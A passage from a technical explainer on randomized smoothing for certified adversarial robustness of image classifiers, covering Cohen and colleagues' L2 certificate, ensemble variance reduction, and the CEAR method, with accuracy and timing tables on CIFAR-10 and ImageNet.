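in L2 can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. In practice p_B is set to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5:

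| Proved share of copies with the winning label | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

The proof works because an attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the winning label can't lose many votes. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case for the defender is a straight decision boundary at right angles to δ. In that case, the winner's share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

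nMutant also counts labels under random changes to the image, and in the linear case its count measures the distance to the boundary. Smoothing gives that relationship a guarantee for any network, though the guarantee covers the winner of the noisy vote and not the network's label for the original image. The argument doesn't extend to a vote among mutants. Moving the image shifts the noisy copies by a known amount, but the mutants stay as they were, and nothing limits how many of them change their label for the new image.

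Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its share of the vote, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. The number of copies limits the radius. If all 100,000 agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 99.993%, and the radius is 3.8σ. With 100 copies, the radius would be at most 1.5σ.

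Certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Answering without computing a radius took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, and the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can't change the winner but can make the vote close enough to cause frequent abstentions.

More noise extends the radius but hides more of the picture. Each row of this ImageNet table uses the best noise level for its radius:

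| L2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change with an L2 length of 1.0 is enough to alter 100 pixels by 25 of their 255 steps each.

### Smoothing an ensemble

The proof makes no assumption about what labels the noisy copies, so an ensemble can do it. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) average the logits of k networks and explain why this increases the radius. Noise makes the gap between the top two logits vary from copy to copy, and the winner loses a vote whenever the gap turns negative. If the noise affects any two networks with correlation ζ, averaging multiplies the variance of the gap by

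(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

Suppose there are two labels, the gap has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and ζ is 0.5. A single network gives the winning label to 84% of copies. Averaging ten networks cuts the variance to 55% of the single-network value, which raises the share to 91% and makes the radius 35% larger. The variance can't fall below 50% of that value, and the radius can't grow by more than 41%, however many networks the defender adds. If the mean gap favours a wrong label, averaging makes that label more stable too.

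On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks that differed only in their random seeds had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their best member. The main drawback is the extra computation, since every network has to label every noisy copy of the input. Horváth and colleagues cut certification time by a factor of up to 55 by taking samples in stages and stopping once the result for a chosen radius is clear. They also run a few members first and use the full ensemble only when those members disagree.

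*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) makes the members more varied by training five networks with different amounts of noise. Each network learns from a teacher network's softened probabilities instead of plain labels. One version averages the members' probabilities, giving more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. Another uses the geometric median, the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' lists, so one badly misled member has less influence. The certificate comes from applying Cohen and colleagues' formula to the whole ensemble as a single classifier.

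These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for one smoothed network, an older smoothed ensemble called SWEEN, and the weighted version of CEAR. A radius of 0 means only that the label is correct and the system didn't abstain.

| Noise σ | Radius | One network | SWEEN | CEAR, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64% | 68% | 68% |
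| 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 42% | 43% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 20% |

At the nonzero radii in this table, more than half of CEAR's gain comes from simply using an ensemble, and its own techniques add three or four points. More noise still reduces its accuracy at radius 0, which falls from 76% to 47% as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.0.

Sadig and colleagues report times of 162 to 171 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, about five times as long as for one network. That is under 20 milliseconds per image, so these times can hardly include certification with close to 100,000 copies. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured, certifying 10,000 images with five networks would take almost nine days.

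CEAR also adds noise to hide its gradients, and attacks made against one member at a time succeeded less often against it than against SWEEN. This is weak evidence of how well it would resist an adaptive attack on the whole ensemble, but the certificates hold whether or not the gradients are hidden.

But they hold only within their L2 radius. At a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, CEAR's best certified accuracy is 10%.
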